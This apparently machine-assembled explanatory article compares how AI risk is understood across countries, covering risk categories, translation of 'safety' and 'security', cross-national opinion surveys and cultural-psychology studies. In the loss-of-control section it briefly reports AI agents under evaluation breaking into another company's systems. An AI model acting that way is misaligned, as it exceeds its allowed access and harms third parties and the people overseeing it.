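# AI risk discourse across countries and cultures

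## The meanings of AI risk and the discussions compared

AI risk discourse is what the public, the media, experts and officials say about the dangers of artificial intelligence, and how they say it. It varies a good deal between countries. Some people worry most that machines will escape human control, others that their country will depend on foreign companies for a basic technology, or will not get the technology at all. They all use the phrase "AI risk", and often assume that everyone else means the same thing.

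Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of work, such as drafting a letter, writing a program, or answering a question about a rash. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power for frontier AI, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Its definition also includes AI agents, systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help.

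Few countries make frontier AI systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly created in 2025, reports that the United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China has 15%. Companies in those two countries develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, and nearly all other countries import frontier AI.

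### Six things people call AI risk

**Loss of control and extinction.** Loss of control is the risk that AI systems act against human intentions and people can no longer correct or stop them. Its most extreme form is existential risk, which means human extinction or permanent and drastic damage to humanity's future. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had all been present together in a real system. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it did not treat the uncertainty as reassuring either.

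In cases of **misuse**, a person with bad intentions does harm and AI makes it easier. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers fraud, blackmail, cyberattacks and biological weapons under this heading. Several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices build biological weapons.

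**Violated rights and discrimination.** An AI system can violate rights or discriminate while working much as its owner intended, for instance by exposing private information or serving some groups worse than others. This category overlaps with misuse. Using AI to make fake sexual images of real women, for example, is both a crime and a violation of the women's rights.

**Job losses.** AI may displace workers. The UN panel warns that it may also shift wealth from labour to capital unless governments and employers invest in skills and labour-market institutions.

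Exploitation means that powerful companies take data and cheap labour from poorer places and keep most of the gain. Dependence means that a country relies on systems it cannot build, inspect or fully adapt.

**Missing the benefits.** The danger here is going without AI. Bengio and colleagues report that over half the population uses AI in some countries, while probably less than 10% still does across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

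The boundaries between these meanings of AI risk are not firm. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) argues that the central risk for poorer countries is exclusion. Older systems of extraction needed their workers, it argues, whereas very advanced AI might leave the world economy with no need for these countries' labour, markets or political cooperation. That worry combines lost work, dependence and missed benefits.

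A published list of risks does not always show what its compilers fear. The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. The 2026 edition leaves them out to concentrate on risks at the frontier, and says it is meant to complement the UN panel, which considers the broader concerns. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel. The two projects cover different risks because they have divided the work, not because they represent cultures with different fears.

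### One hospital chatbot, six dangers

Suppose that a public hospital in a lower-income country introduces a foreign company's chatbot to question arriving patients and suggest diagnoses to nurses. Some real programmes are similar. In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a $50 million project that aims to bring AI tools to 1,000 African primary care clinics by 2028 (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions*). Rwanda planned to test the technology in more than 50 clinics. According to *Rwanda to test AI-powered technology in clinics* (Africanews, 2026), the country has one health worker per 1,000 patients, against a recommended four, and a health ministry official said the tools would strengthen clinical judgment, not replace it. In February Anthropic, another American AI company, announced a three-year agreement with Rwanda's government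 that covers health, education and the public sector (Anthropic, 2026).

Each meaning of "AI risk" picks out a different danger in the invented hospital, and with it a different culprit and remedy.

| Meaning | What goes wrong | Who or what is at fault | What should happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | The chatbot, now able to order tests and drugs, shortens queues in ways staff did not intend and cannot easily stop | Developers who cannot guarantee that an agent follows instructions | Tests before use, narrow permissions, a reliable way to shut it down |
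| Misuse | A criminal extracts patient records and blackmails the patients | The criminal, and whoever left the system open | Access controls, policing |
| Violated rights | The chatbot understands a minority language badly, and its speakers get worse advice | The developer's data, and a hospital that never checked | Audits, a right to a human decision |
| Lost work | The ministry stops hiring intake nurses and clerks | The employer's choices | Retraining, negotiation with staff |
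| Exploitation and dependence | Patients' conversations improve the company's product, and the company then raises the price | The contract, and the lack of local alternatives | Local control of data, domestic models |
| Missing the benefits | The hospital waits five years, and patients whom the chatbot would have helped get no care | Excessive caution, or a lack of money and electricity | Faster adoption, public investment |

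People who worry about human extinction see the first row as a small case of a problem that would matter far more in a much more capable system, though they do not expect a hospital chatbot itself to cause extinction.

All six dangers can be present at once, and their remedies conflict. Long testing reduces the chance of losing control but lengthens the wait for care. A domestic model reduces dependence but may well be more expensive or less effective. A health minister and a civil rights lawyer could therefore agree on every fact about this chatbot and still disagree about its main danger.

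### Frames, the Global South and sovereign AI

Each row of the table amounts to a frame, a way of presenting an issue that selects what the problem is, who caused it and what should be done. A definition can also frame an issue. The UN panel describes AI systems as machine systems that perceive, learn and act. In *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) objects that this wording leaves out the people who design and train the systems, and so obscures who should answer for the harm. Salvaggio concedes that the panel elsewhere names design and deployment decisions as the main causes of harm, so the dispute is over which of the two statements policymakers will copy.

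Frames can also serve national interests. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?*, an essay on the website of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Dong (2025) argues that countries now compete to define AI risk. In Dong's account, American talk of existential risk from frontier models presents American companies as both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. European talk of ethics and trustworthy AI extends Europe's expertise in data protection, and China's description of AI safety as a "global public good" challenges Western dominance. Dong does not conclude that the dangers are imaginary. The essay first appeared in *China Daily*, a state newspaper, so it is itself part of the competition it describes. Dong's interpretation also does not test whether national interests produced these frames, which could suit those interests but have other origins.

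"Global South" is a loose political term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East. Politicians use it to claim a common position. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report*, the Indian minister Ashwini Vaishnaw wrote that for "India and the Global South" AI safety is closely tied to inclusion and institutional readiness. But the term covers both countries with large technology industries and countries where many homes lack electricity, and it hides divisions within each country. *The Invisibility Hypothesis* predicts that wealthy, well-connected people in poorer countries will stay part of an AI-driven economy while the poorest drop out.

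Sovereign AI refers to AI models, data or computing power that a state or people controls without depending on foreigners. Full independence is rare, and *Sovereign AI* (2025) treats sovereignty as a matter of degree across data, computing power, models and norms. One of its examples is the United Arab Emirates, which is building its "sovereign" cloud with Microsoft. *The Environmental Cost of Digital Sovereignty* (2026) distinguishes sovereign AI from data sovereignty, which concerns legal jurisdiction over personal and government data. The invented hospital could keep every patient record under national law and still send its questions to a model that only a foreign company can change. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026) traces the language of sovereignty through Indigenous communities and social movements as well as states, and notes that their purposes may differ from a government's.

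### Four kinds of discussion

Public opinion is what ordinary people think, usually as pollsters record it. Media coverage is what news outlets choose to publish. Elite debate takes place among officials, business leaders, researchers and commentators. State messaging is what a government tells its own citizens and foreign audiences through speeches, strategies and official media.

A country can look calm about AI risk in one discussion and alarmed in another because different people are speaking, for different reasons. Surveys include many people who have hardly thought about AI. Journalists favour events and conflict. Researchers may spend their careers on a danger that most voters have never heard of, and a ministry that wants investment has reason to sound confident.

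China is a good example of this gap. Surveys generally find its public hopeful about AI, but according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a research institute in Washington, concern about AI safety began with a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s and gained senior advocates, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew Yao. Most of the sources collected in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* are in Chinese and on local platforms, and many are speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences, which suggests that such warnings are not meant just for foreigners.

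A single text can also combine different kinds of discussion. *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, carried Bengio's warning that science cannot guarantee AI will not cause catastrophic harm. The article is state media coverage, but the warning comes from a Canadian scientist, and printing it does not make it the Chinese government's position.

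No country or continent has a single view of AI risk. Many African governments hope that AI will let them skip stages of development, but Tony Elumelu, a Nigerian businessman, has said that Africa should not even talk about AI while it lacks widespread access to electricity. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (2025) records calls for a regional safety taskforce and an African AI safety institute. In the United States, members of an official advisory panel argued over whether the government's AI safety institute should define safety broadly or narrowly.

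### Safety, security and *anquan*

Some apparent differences between countries come from translation. English separates safety from security. In *Not All Anquan Is the Same*, Zhao (2026) explains that safety is about the harm a system may do to its surroundings, while security is about the harm its surroundings may do to the system. If a hospital chatbot misreads a note and recommends ten times the right dose, that is a safety failure. If it recommends that dose because an intruder tampered with it, security failed first.

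Chinese normally uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the new English name signalled a shift towards national security and crime. Chinese translations usually use *anquan* in both names. Zhao, of Wuhan University, proposes that engineers write *anbao* for security and keep *anquan* for safety. Zhao stresses that Chinese researchers understand the difference but lack a stable way to record it in titles, checklists and standards.

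Translators into English have to choose between "safety" and "security". A 2024 Chinese standard for generative AI uses "security" in its own English title. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, chose "safety" for its translation, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), because the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems, not deliberate sabotage. CSET's editors add that the standard primarily aims to stop AI from producing content the Communist Party finds objectionable, which neither English word suggests.

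The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions that a Chinese pledge on "AI safety" may put political security first. It disputes the view of Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who argues that the same ambiguous term has begun to include existential risk. Because the term can cover both, its use alone does not show whether Chinese and Western concerns are converging.

Other languages raise the same difficulty. Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* that the Russian *bezopasnost* also covers both safety and security, which once mattered in nuclear diplomacy. American officials found it easier to share safety techniques than security techniques, which could expose weaknesses in their own systems, so negotiators had to specify which they meant. Spanish uses *seguridad* for both and distinguishes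 them with adjectives. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this in the title its *Glosario de Seguridad del OIEA* (2018) gives for its successor, which refers to "technological" and "physical" nuclear *seguridad*. French has separate nouns, and the IAEA's *Glossaire de sûreté de l’AIEA* (2018) uses *sûreté* for safety and *sécurité* for security.

*Security, Sicherheit, ānquán* (2024), a linguistic comparison of English, German and Chinese, reports that the words differ in meaning more than many people would expect and that the differences are related to culture. But Chinese is not the only language with a single word for both safety and security, and it would be rash to infer a distinctively Chinese attitude to AI from *anquan*.

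### Are the differences real, and does culture cause them?

A reported difference between countries may come from the method used to find it. A translated survey question may bring hackers to mind in one language and faulty machines in another. A study that compares Chinese leaders' speeches with American opinion polls is comparing two kinds of discussion as well as two countries.

The other question is whether culture, the values and habits of thought that people share and pass on, explains the differences that remain after such checks. Wealth, politics and a country's place in the AI industry could also explain them. A health ministry with one worker per 1,000 patients has a strong reason to fear missing the benefits of AI, whatever its citizens' traditions. That explanation may also be too simple. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) raises two objections to the idea that African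 governments treat AI safety as a luxury good, to be addressed once basic needs are met. First, disinformation, misuse of surveillance and displaced labour already affect African countries, so safety is a present concern. Second, outside influence and incentives that favour adoption have helped to push safety down the agenda.

A difference in how two countries view AI is not enough to support a cultural explanation if the countries also differ in income, government and industry. The evidence would be stronger if countries similar in those respects still disagreed about AI, and if separate measurements of their people's values predicted how they disagreed.

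## What opinion surveys find across countries

Pollsters have asked people in several dozen countries about AI. Americans sound worried almost regardless of the question, while people in China and much of Southeast Asia mostly sound hopeful. Italians, Brazilians and Indians seem anxious in some surveys and relaxed in others, so relying on any single ranking would be unwise.

### Two rankings that disagree

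In 2025 the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, asked adults in 25 countries how the "increased use of artificial intelligence in daily life" made them feel. The choices were more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of 28,333 people outside the United States, interviewed between January and April, and 5,023 Americans, who replied in June. Interviewers telephoned people in 13 countries, most of them rich, and met them face to face in 10 others, including India, Brazil and Nigeria. The Australians and Americans belonged to standing survey panels.

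Across the countries surveyed, a median of 34% of adults were mainly concerned about AI and 16% were mainly excited. Concern was highest in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece, at about half of adults, and lowest in South Korea (16%) and India (19%). The American figure had barely changed a year later, when Pew Research Center (2026) found 52% of Americans mainly concerned and 9% mainly excited.

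In July and August 2025, the research consultancy GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 markets, asking how serious they considered each of a list of possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share of Gen Z, the generation born from the late 1990s onwards, who answered "very serious". The table below lists those shares in its last column, next to the answers that Poushter and colleagues collected from adults of all ages.

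| Country | Mainly concerned | Mainly excited | Equally both | No answer | Gen Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 10% | 38% | 1% | 40% |
| Italy | 50% | 12% | 37% | 2% | 13% |
| Australia | 49% | 13% | 38% | 0% | 34% |
| Brazil | 48% | 10% | 37% | 5% | 23% |
| Indonesia | 32% | 14% | 49% | 5% | 39% |
| Japan | 28% | 16% | 55% | 1% | 12% |
| India | 19% | 16% | 39% | 26% | 40% |
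| South Korea | 16% | 22% | 61% | 1% | 21% |
| China | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | not surveyed | 13% |

The United States and Australia rank near the top for concern in both surveys. Italy and India swap positions between the two, with Italian adults among the most concerned in the first survey and young Italians among the least alarmed in the second.

Age accounts for some of the Italian gap. Among Italians under 35, Poushter and colleagues found 34% mainly concerned, compared with 58% of those aged 50 and over. Brazil had a similar split, 32% and 60%. But 34% is about the median for adults of all ages across the 25 countries, while GlobeScan's 13% is close to the bottom of its list, so Italy would rank differently in the two surveys even if both had covered only young people.

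Italy also looks fairly calm in a third survey, YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans*, which covered nine countries in August 2025. In the five continental European countries, including Italy, between 14% and 27% of people thought AI's drawbacks would outweigh its benefits, compared with 31% to 36% in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Apparently, Italians can be more concerned than excited about AI and still expect it to do more good than harm.

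### Excited and nervous at once

Low concern in the Pew survey does not mean enthusiasm. Only 16% of South Koreans were more concerned than excited, but another 61% were equally concerned and excited, so 77% felt at least as much concern as excitement. The question measures the balance between the two feelings, so someone who feels both intensely gives the same answer as someone who feels a little of each.

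The AI Monitor, a survey by the Paris-based polling company Ipsos, asks people separately whether they agree that products and services using AI make them nervous and whether they agree that such products make them excited. The 2025 round reached 23,216 adults in 30 countries between March 21 and April 4, according to Stanford HAI's *Public Opinion* (2026), a chapter in Stanford University's annual AI Index. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that on average 53% were nervous and 52% were excited. Those figures add up to more than 100%, so some people must have agreed with both statements.

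Nervousness and excitement about AI also change separately. The share of people who were nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2025, though the set of countries surveyed changed. Between 2024 and 2025 it rose by 2 points, while the share who were excited hardly changed. In India, nervousness rose by 14 points over that year, the largest increase in any country Ipsos surveyed, yet excitement still rose by 2 points. Across all the countries, the share who thought AI products had more benefits than drawbacks rose from 55% to 59% over the same period. Taken alone, the benefits and nervousness questions would therefore suggest opposite trends in attitudes to AI.

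In the 2025 round, excitement about AI was highest in China and Indonesia, where fewer than half of respondents were nervous. People in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore were more often excited than nervous. Over 60% of respondents in Southeast Asia thought AI would save them time, compared with 78% in China and 56% worldwide. Stanford HAI treats Southeast Asia as optimistic because more than 80% of people in those four countries expect AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, but this is weak evidence of optimism because a person who dreads AI could agree.

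Japan's answers are harder to interpret because it has some of the lowest rates of agreement of any country with both the positive and negative Ipsos statements, according to Stanford HAI. Japanese respondents may only be slow to agree with survey statements in general. Stanford HAI also reports that when a question made people choose whether AI would create or eliminate more jobs, over 60% in Japan chose creation, while 67% of Americans and 68% of Canadians chose elimination. Japan's low agreement on other questions therefore doesn't necessarily reflect pessimism or indifference.

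### Richer and poorer countries

Two further surveys find more optimism in poorer countries. In winter 2024–25, University of Melbourne researchers, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries online for *Trust, attitudes and use of AI* (2025). People in emerging economies trusted AI more and were more positive about it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) add in *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* that these people also report more AI training and literacy.

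For a 2026 report, the London consultancy Public First asked more than 18,000 people in 15 countries whether AI would make society better or worse. GZERO Media (2026) reported that Americans and Canadians were the most negative, followed by the French, British and Germans. Nigerians were the most positive, followed by the Vietnamese, Indians and Brazilians.

Brazil's place there is surprising, because nearly half of Brazilians had told Pew a year earlier that they were more concerned than excited. They may have changed their minds, or they may think that a technology that worries them in daily life will still improve society. The Public First poll's American results are also puzzling. Americans were among the most negative about AI's effect on society, but their balance of feeling about AI was still just positive after falling steeply over two years, according to The Next Web's *The world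 thinks China is winning the AI race*.

### Why young Indians look alarmed when Indian adults do not

In the Pew survey, 19% of Indians were mainly concerned about AI, the second-lowest share among 25 countries. In the GlobeScan survey, 40% of young Indians called the dangers of AI "very serious", tied with young Americans for the highest share across 33 markets. The two organisations ran their surveys only a few months apart.

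The two questions are worded differently enough that the same person can give both answers without contradiction. A student in Pune might prepare for exams with a chatbot and fear that AI will take the office job she hopes to get. She could tell Pew that she is equally concerned and excited, agree with both Ipsos statements, and tell GlobeScan that the dangers are very serious. Pew found that 39% of Indians were equally concerned and excited. But wording does not explain why India's rank changes so much, because Americans answered the same two questions and ranked near the top both times.

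Age does not explain why a survey of young Indians would show more alarm. Poushter and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in concern between younger and older Indians. In the countries where they did find a difference, including the United States, older people were more concerned. If India followed that pattern, a survey of its young people should show less alarm.

Missing answers matter more. In India, 26% of people gave no answer to the question about excitement and concern, the highest share in any country. Excluding them raises the share of Indians who were mainly concerned from 19% to about 26%. That is still the third-lowest share when every country is adjusted the same way, above only South Korea and Israel. The adjustment assumes that people who gave no answer would have answered like everyone else, which is doubtful if many of them did not know what AI was.

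Only 14% of Indian adults had heard or read a lot about AI, while 35% had heard nothing and 19% gave no answer. Even among Indians under 35, only 19% had heard a lot. People who answer online surveys have probably heard more. But in many countries, people who had heard a lot about AI were more likely than others to be mainly excited, so greater awareness alone should have made GlobeScan's respondents look more positive. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of polling by the AI governance research centre GovAI, offers a possible explanation. It finds that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic but can also worry more about particular risks. The same people may therefore sound hopeful when asked about their overall mood and alarmed when asked about dangers.

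Sampling is the most likely reason for the change of rank, though the published figures are not enough to confirm it. Pew's interviewers visited a national sample of Indians, including many who are rarely online. The young Indians in GlobeScan's online survey were all internet users, and may well have been more urban, better educated and closer to the jobs that AI threatens. The same explanation could fit Indonesia, where 39% of Gen Z chose "very serious". It fits Nigeria less well, since only 28% of young Nigerians gave that answer even though GlobeScan surveyed them online too.

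GlobeScan's national figures are also less precise than they look. It surveyed about 970 people per market on average, and only some of them were Gen Z. Even a perfectly random sample of 200 young people in a country would have a margin of error of about seven points either way. The gap between India and China is far too wide to be due to chance, but the order of India, Indonesia and South Africa could be.

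Asking the same Indians both questions would narrow down the explanations. So would checking how many young Indians call the other problems on GlobeScan's list "very serious", because some people give that answer to almost everything.

### Trust in governments to regulate AI

Pew also asked how far people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. The median was 55%, with results ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India, where 71% had "a lot" of trust. Trust was also high in Indonesia (74%) and Israel (72%). It was generally greater among people who were excited about AI and among those who supported the governing party. In the United States, 54% of Republicans and people leaning Republican trusted their country to regulate AI, compared with 36% of Democrats and people leaning Democratic. The answers probably reflect, in large part, people's views of whoever holds office rather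 than their views of AI.

Ipsos also found high trust in Southeast Asia, where 81% of Singaporeans and 76% of Indonesians trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with an average of 54% across all countries surveyed. The United States came last at 31%. But in Pew's survey (Poushter and colleagues), 44% of Americans trusted their country to regulate AI, which put the United States ahead of Greece and of four countries that had ranked above it in the Ipsos survey: Japan, Italy, Brazil and Argentina. One possible reason is that Pew asked about trust in the country, while Ipsos asked about trust in the government. An American who dislikes the president may still trust the courts or the states.

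People in some countries trust foreign powers to regulate AI more than they trust their own country. In Nigeria, 46% trusted Nigeria to regulate AI, while 79% trusted the United States and 79% trusted China. Kenyans trusted the United States, China and the European Union somewhat more than Kenya. Trust in China was low elsewhere, at 13% in the United States and 7% in Japan. Across the 25 countries, a median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% trusted the United States and 27% trusted China.

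These figures do not show whom people trust to build AI. The Next Web reports that respondents in the Public First poll trusted models from their own country most, then Japanese and American ones. It also reports that most of those who distrusted American models used ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini anyway. *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026), from the polling company Morning Consult, measures trust in AI mainly by asking whether people trust AI brands to do the right thing, so a country could score well because its people like a few familiar companies.

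Support for regulation is not a reliable sign of fear either. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Chinese respondents were among the most likely to agree that AI requires regulation. The researchers then asked everyone to choose between pairs of invented regulatory proposals, which varied in whether they aimed at innovation or safety, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international.

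Across all seven countries, people chose a proposal 12 percentage points more often when it aimed at safety. The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, modest in India, and too small to distinguish from chance in China. Chinese respondents apparently want rules for AI but don't clearly put safety ahead of innovation. They also preferred national rules to international ones. Americans had no clear preference between the two, and people in the other five countries favoured international rules.

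### Who answers, and how

Online surveys are least accurate in countries where many people are offline. In the Melbourne and KPMG survey, more than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most of Europe and North America. But in figures for whole populations, AI use is higher in richer countries. Stanford HAI points out that the survey's Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and highly educated. In India, about a third of adults told Pew they had never heard of AI, so it is unlikely that nearly all workers there use it.

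The Melbourne researchers found that the differences between countries remained after they controlled for age and education. This check is useful, but it does not make the sample representative. A graduate in Lagos who joins an online panel may differ from a graduate of the same age in a small town who does not, and these controls treat the two as alike. The surveys are therefore good evidence about people with internet access in poorer countries, who may have considerable influence over policy, and weaker evidence about everyone else.

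Pew's interviews avoid much of that problem, but in some countries many people did not answer the question about excitement and concern. In the countries where Pew interviewed people by telephone, no more than 6% did not answer. In the face-to-face countries, the share ranged from 5% in Brazil and Indonesia to 26% in India, with Turkey and Nigeria at 20%. The countries with high shares look less concerned partly because fewer people there expressed any view.

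People also differ in how they answer questionnaires. Some tend to agree with any statement, a habit survey researchers call acquiescence, and others prefer the middle of a scale. If these habits are more common in some countries than in others, they produce national differences unrelated to AI. Acquiescence would raise both excitement and nervousness, as in India's 2025 results, but a settled habit cannot easily explain why nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year. A preference for the middle would help explain why 55% of Japanese chose "equally concerned and excited" and only 12% of young Japanese chose "very serious". Asking people to choose between two proposals, as Lundgren and Tallberg did, partly solves this problem because a tendency to agree does not favour either one.

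Survey results from China also call for caution because the government promotes AI, and respondents may hesitate to criticise something it supports, particularly if they doubt that the survey is anonymous. This would affect answers about trust in the government more than answers about saving time. It could also inflate support for regulation, since Beijing regulates AI too. But people can report low concern without fearing the authorities. In GlobeScan's survey, young people in Italy, Japan and Thailand were about as unlikely as young Chinese people to call AI's dangers very serious.

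### Extinction and loss of control

Most of these questions don't specify the danger. GlobeScan's phrase "dangers of artificial intelligence" could bring to mind a scam, a lost job or a machine that nobody can switch off, and people in different countries may think of different ones.

When YouGov asked people in the nine Western countries it surveyed to pick the three most likely causes of human extinction from a list, between 9% and 16% chose robots or AI, and between 53% and 65% chose nuclear war. Because this is a ranking, it does not show how likely people think an AI catastrophe is. Someone could consider one quite probable and still pick three other causes.

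Loss of control ranks higher as a concern when it is compared with more ordinary worries. Just over a third of Public First's respondents ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. Loss of human control over advanced AI was among the most common fears, alongside job losses and misuse, and many people described AI that "takes control", GZERO Media reports. The fear is therefore common among the public as well as among researchers. However, the results are combined for 15 countries, so they do not show whether the fear is as common among Nigerians as among Canadians.

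Ready Research's *AI Public Opinion Polling*, a database of poll questions, shows how much wording matters. Average agreement is 62% across 12 questions about concern over superintelligence and loss of control, which three organisations asked in 10 countries. It is 49% across 13 questions about concern over extinction or catastrophe, also from 10 countries, and 28% across five questions about the perceived risk of extinction, from just two countries. These averages combine different questions and different publics, so they are not a basis for ranking countries. They also don't show that people fear losing control of AI more than extinction, since a person may be concerned about an outcome while thinking it unlikely.

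## Experiments and statistical tests of cultural explanations

Opinion surveys seldom measure the values that might explain why countries differ over AI. Some researchers have tested what theories of cultural difference from psychology and political science predict about attitudes to AI. Small studies that compare two or three groups tend to find cultural differences. Larger studies, covering 20 or more countries, also find that countries differ, but standard measures of culture explain little of the variation in people's attitudes.

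### What the theories predict

The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries on several dimensions, two of which often come up in research on AI. Individualism is how far people put their own independence before their place in a group. Uncertainty avoidance is how uncomfortable people are with ambiguous situations. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) expected individualistic Germans, who value privacy and autonomy, to be more critical of AI than people in collectivist China, who might welcome it if it seemed to serve the common good. High uncertainty avoidance should make people want rules, and *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, gives Poland, France and Italy as examples of countries where it goes with demands for strong oversight.

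The Inglehart–Welzel value map, developed by two political scientists, places countries on two axes. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and respect for authority, to secular ones, and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. The map's prediction about AI is unclear. Flanders and Nungsari (2026) point out in *Conditional Values* that secular people who prize personal freedom could favour AI as progress or oppose it as surveillance. Because the theory allows both results, it is hard to refute. The effects of these values are also hard to separate from those of wealth, since values on the map tend to shift as countries develop.

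A third theory concerns how people see themselves. In the independent view, a person is separate from other people and the environment, and acts on them. In the interdependent view, a person is part of a web of relationships and adjusts to it. *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) predicted that the independent view would lead people to want control over AI, and that the interdependent view would lead them to want a connection with it.

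People differ in anthropomorphism, the tendency to see minds in objects. *Imagining Others' Minds* cites research in which adults in China and India scored higher on this tendency than Americans. People who see a mind in a chatbot should enjoy its company more than people who don't.

### Control over AI or connection with it

In a pilot study, Ge and colleagues asked 373 people to choose which of seven pictures best showed the ideal relationship between a person and the environment. Chinese participants wanted the environment to have more influence on the person than European Americans or African Americans did, as the theory of the self predicts.

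In the main study, 348 people each read about one of six imaginary AI systems, such as one that runs a home or monitors endangered animals, and described their ideal version of it. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in answers came from differences between the three groups.

| What people wanted | European Americans (127) | African Americans (105) | Chinese (116) | Variation between groups |
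|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control over AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 | 5% |
| Connection with AI (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 | 17% |
| AI with autonomy, feelings and similar traits (1 to 2) | 1.24 | 1.36 | 1.68 | 33% |

The difference is smallest on control, the item closest to the fear of losing control. The Chinese average on this item is well above the middle of the scale, so these participants did want control over AI. The larger differences are about whether AI should be a kind of social partner.

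The Chinese participants were younger than the Americans, more often male and higher on the income scale for their country. The differences remained when Ge and colleagues controlled for age, gender, income and familiarity with AI. African Americans also cared more about connection than European Americans did. A country's politics or its place in the AI industry cannot easily explain that difference, because both groups live in the same country.

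However, the main study did not ask participants how they saw themselves, so it does not show that the individuals with an interdependent view of the self are the ones who want connection. It shows only that groups thought to have different views of the self also want different things from AI.

### Seeing a mind in a chatbot

Two experiments by psychologists in Canada came closer to testing a cause, because they measured anthropomorphism and attitudes to chatbots in the same people. In the first, 419 students of East Asian descent and 256 of European descent said how much they would enjoy a warm conversation with a chatbot, a stranger or a friend. Both groups preferred a stranger to a chatbot, but students of European descent did so much more strongly (0.99 standard deviations, against 0.23). East Asian students born in Canada expected to enjoy the chatbot less than those born elsewhere,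 which is consistent with people absorbing such attitudes from the society around them.

The second experiment compared 360 American, 314 Chinese and 310 Japanese adults. Chinese participants expected to enjoy talking to a chatbot more than talking to a stranger, while Americans expected the opposite. Both Asian groups were more inclined than Americans to see technology as having a mind. This statistically accounted for part of the difference in how much they expected to enjoy the chatbot, even after the researchers controlled for exposure to advanced technology.

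Other results fit cultural explanations less well. Participants also read about someone who had bonded with either a chatbot or a human. The Japanese were more unnerved than the Americans in both cases, and both groups' approval fell by about the same amount when the bond was with a chatbot rather than a human. In the first experiment, the two groups of students did not differ in animism, the belief that objects have spirits, which is a common explanation for East Asian comfort with robots. Participants in both experiments did not talk to a chatbot themselves.

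*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) reports that users from countries culturally more distant from the United States tended to find a chatbot more humanlike, with a correlation of 0.52 across countries. But the number of countries was small, and chance alone would produce a correlation that strong about one time in eight.

### Seventy-one statements in Germany and China

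Brauner and colleagues asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany about 71 things AI might do within ten years, from flying aircraft to deciding matters of life and death. Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average overall value was about +20 for the Chinese participants and −12 for the Germans. The Germans also saw more risk (18.4 against 3.5) and less benefit (7.1 against 21.5). The two groups did not differ significantly in how likely they thought these developments were.

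In the regressions, the benefit of a development predicted the Germans' overall valuation of it about twice as strongly as its risk did (coefficients of 0.72 and −0.34), even though these averages suggest that Germans dwell on the risks of AI. Among the Chinese participants, benefit and risk predicted overall value roughly equally (0.48 and −0.46).

The most striking contrasts in the data are the least reliable. On average, German participants rated the risk of humans losing control of AI at 70, while Chinese participants rated it at 7. But each person rated only 15 statements, so about a dozen people in each group would have rated this one.

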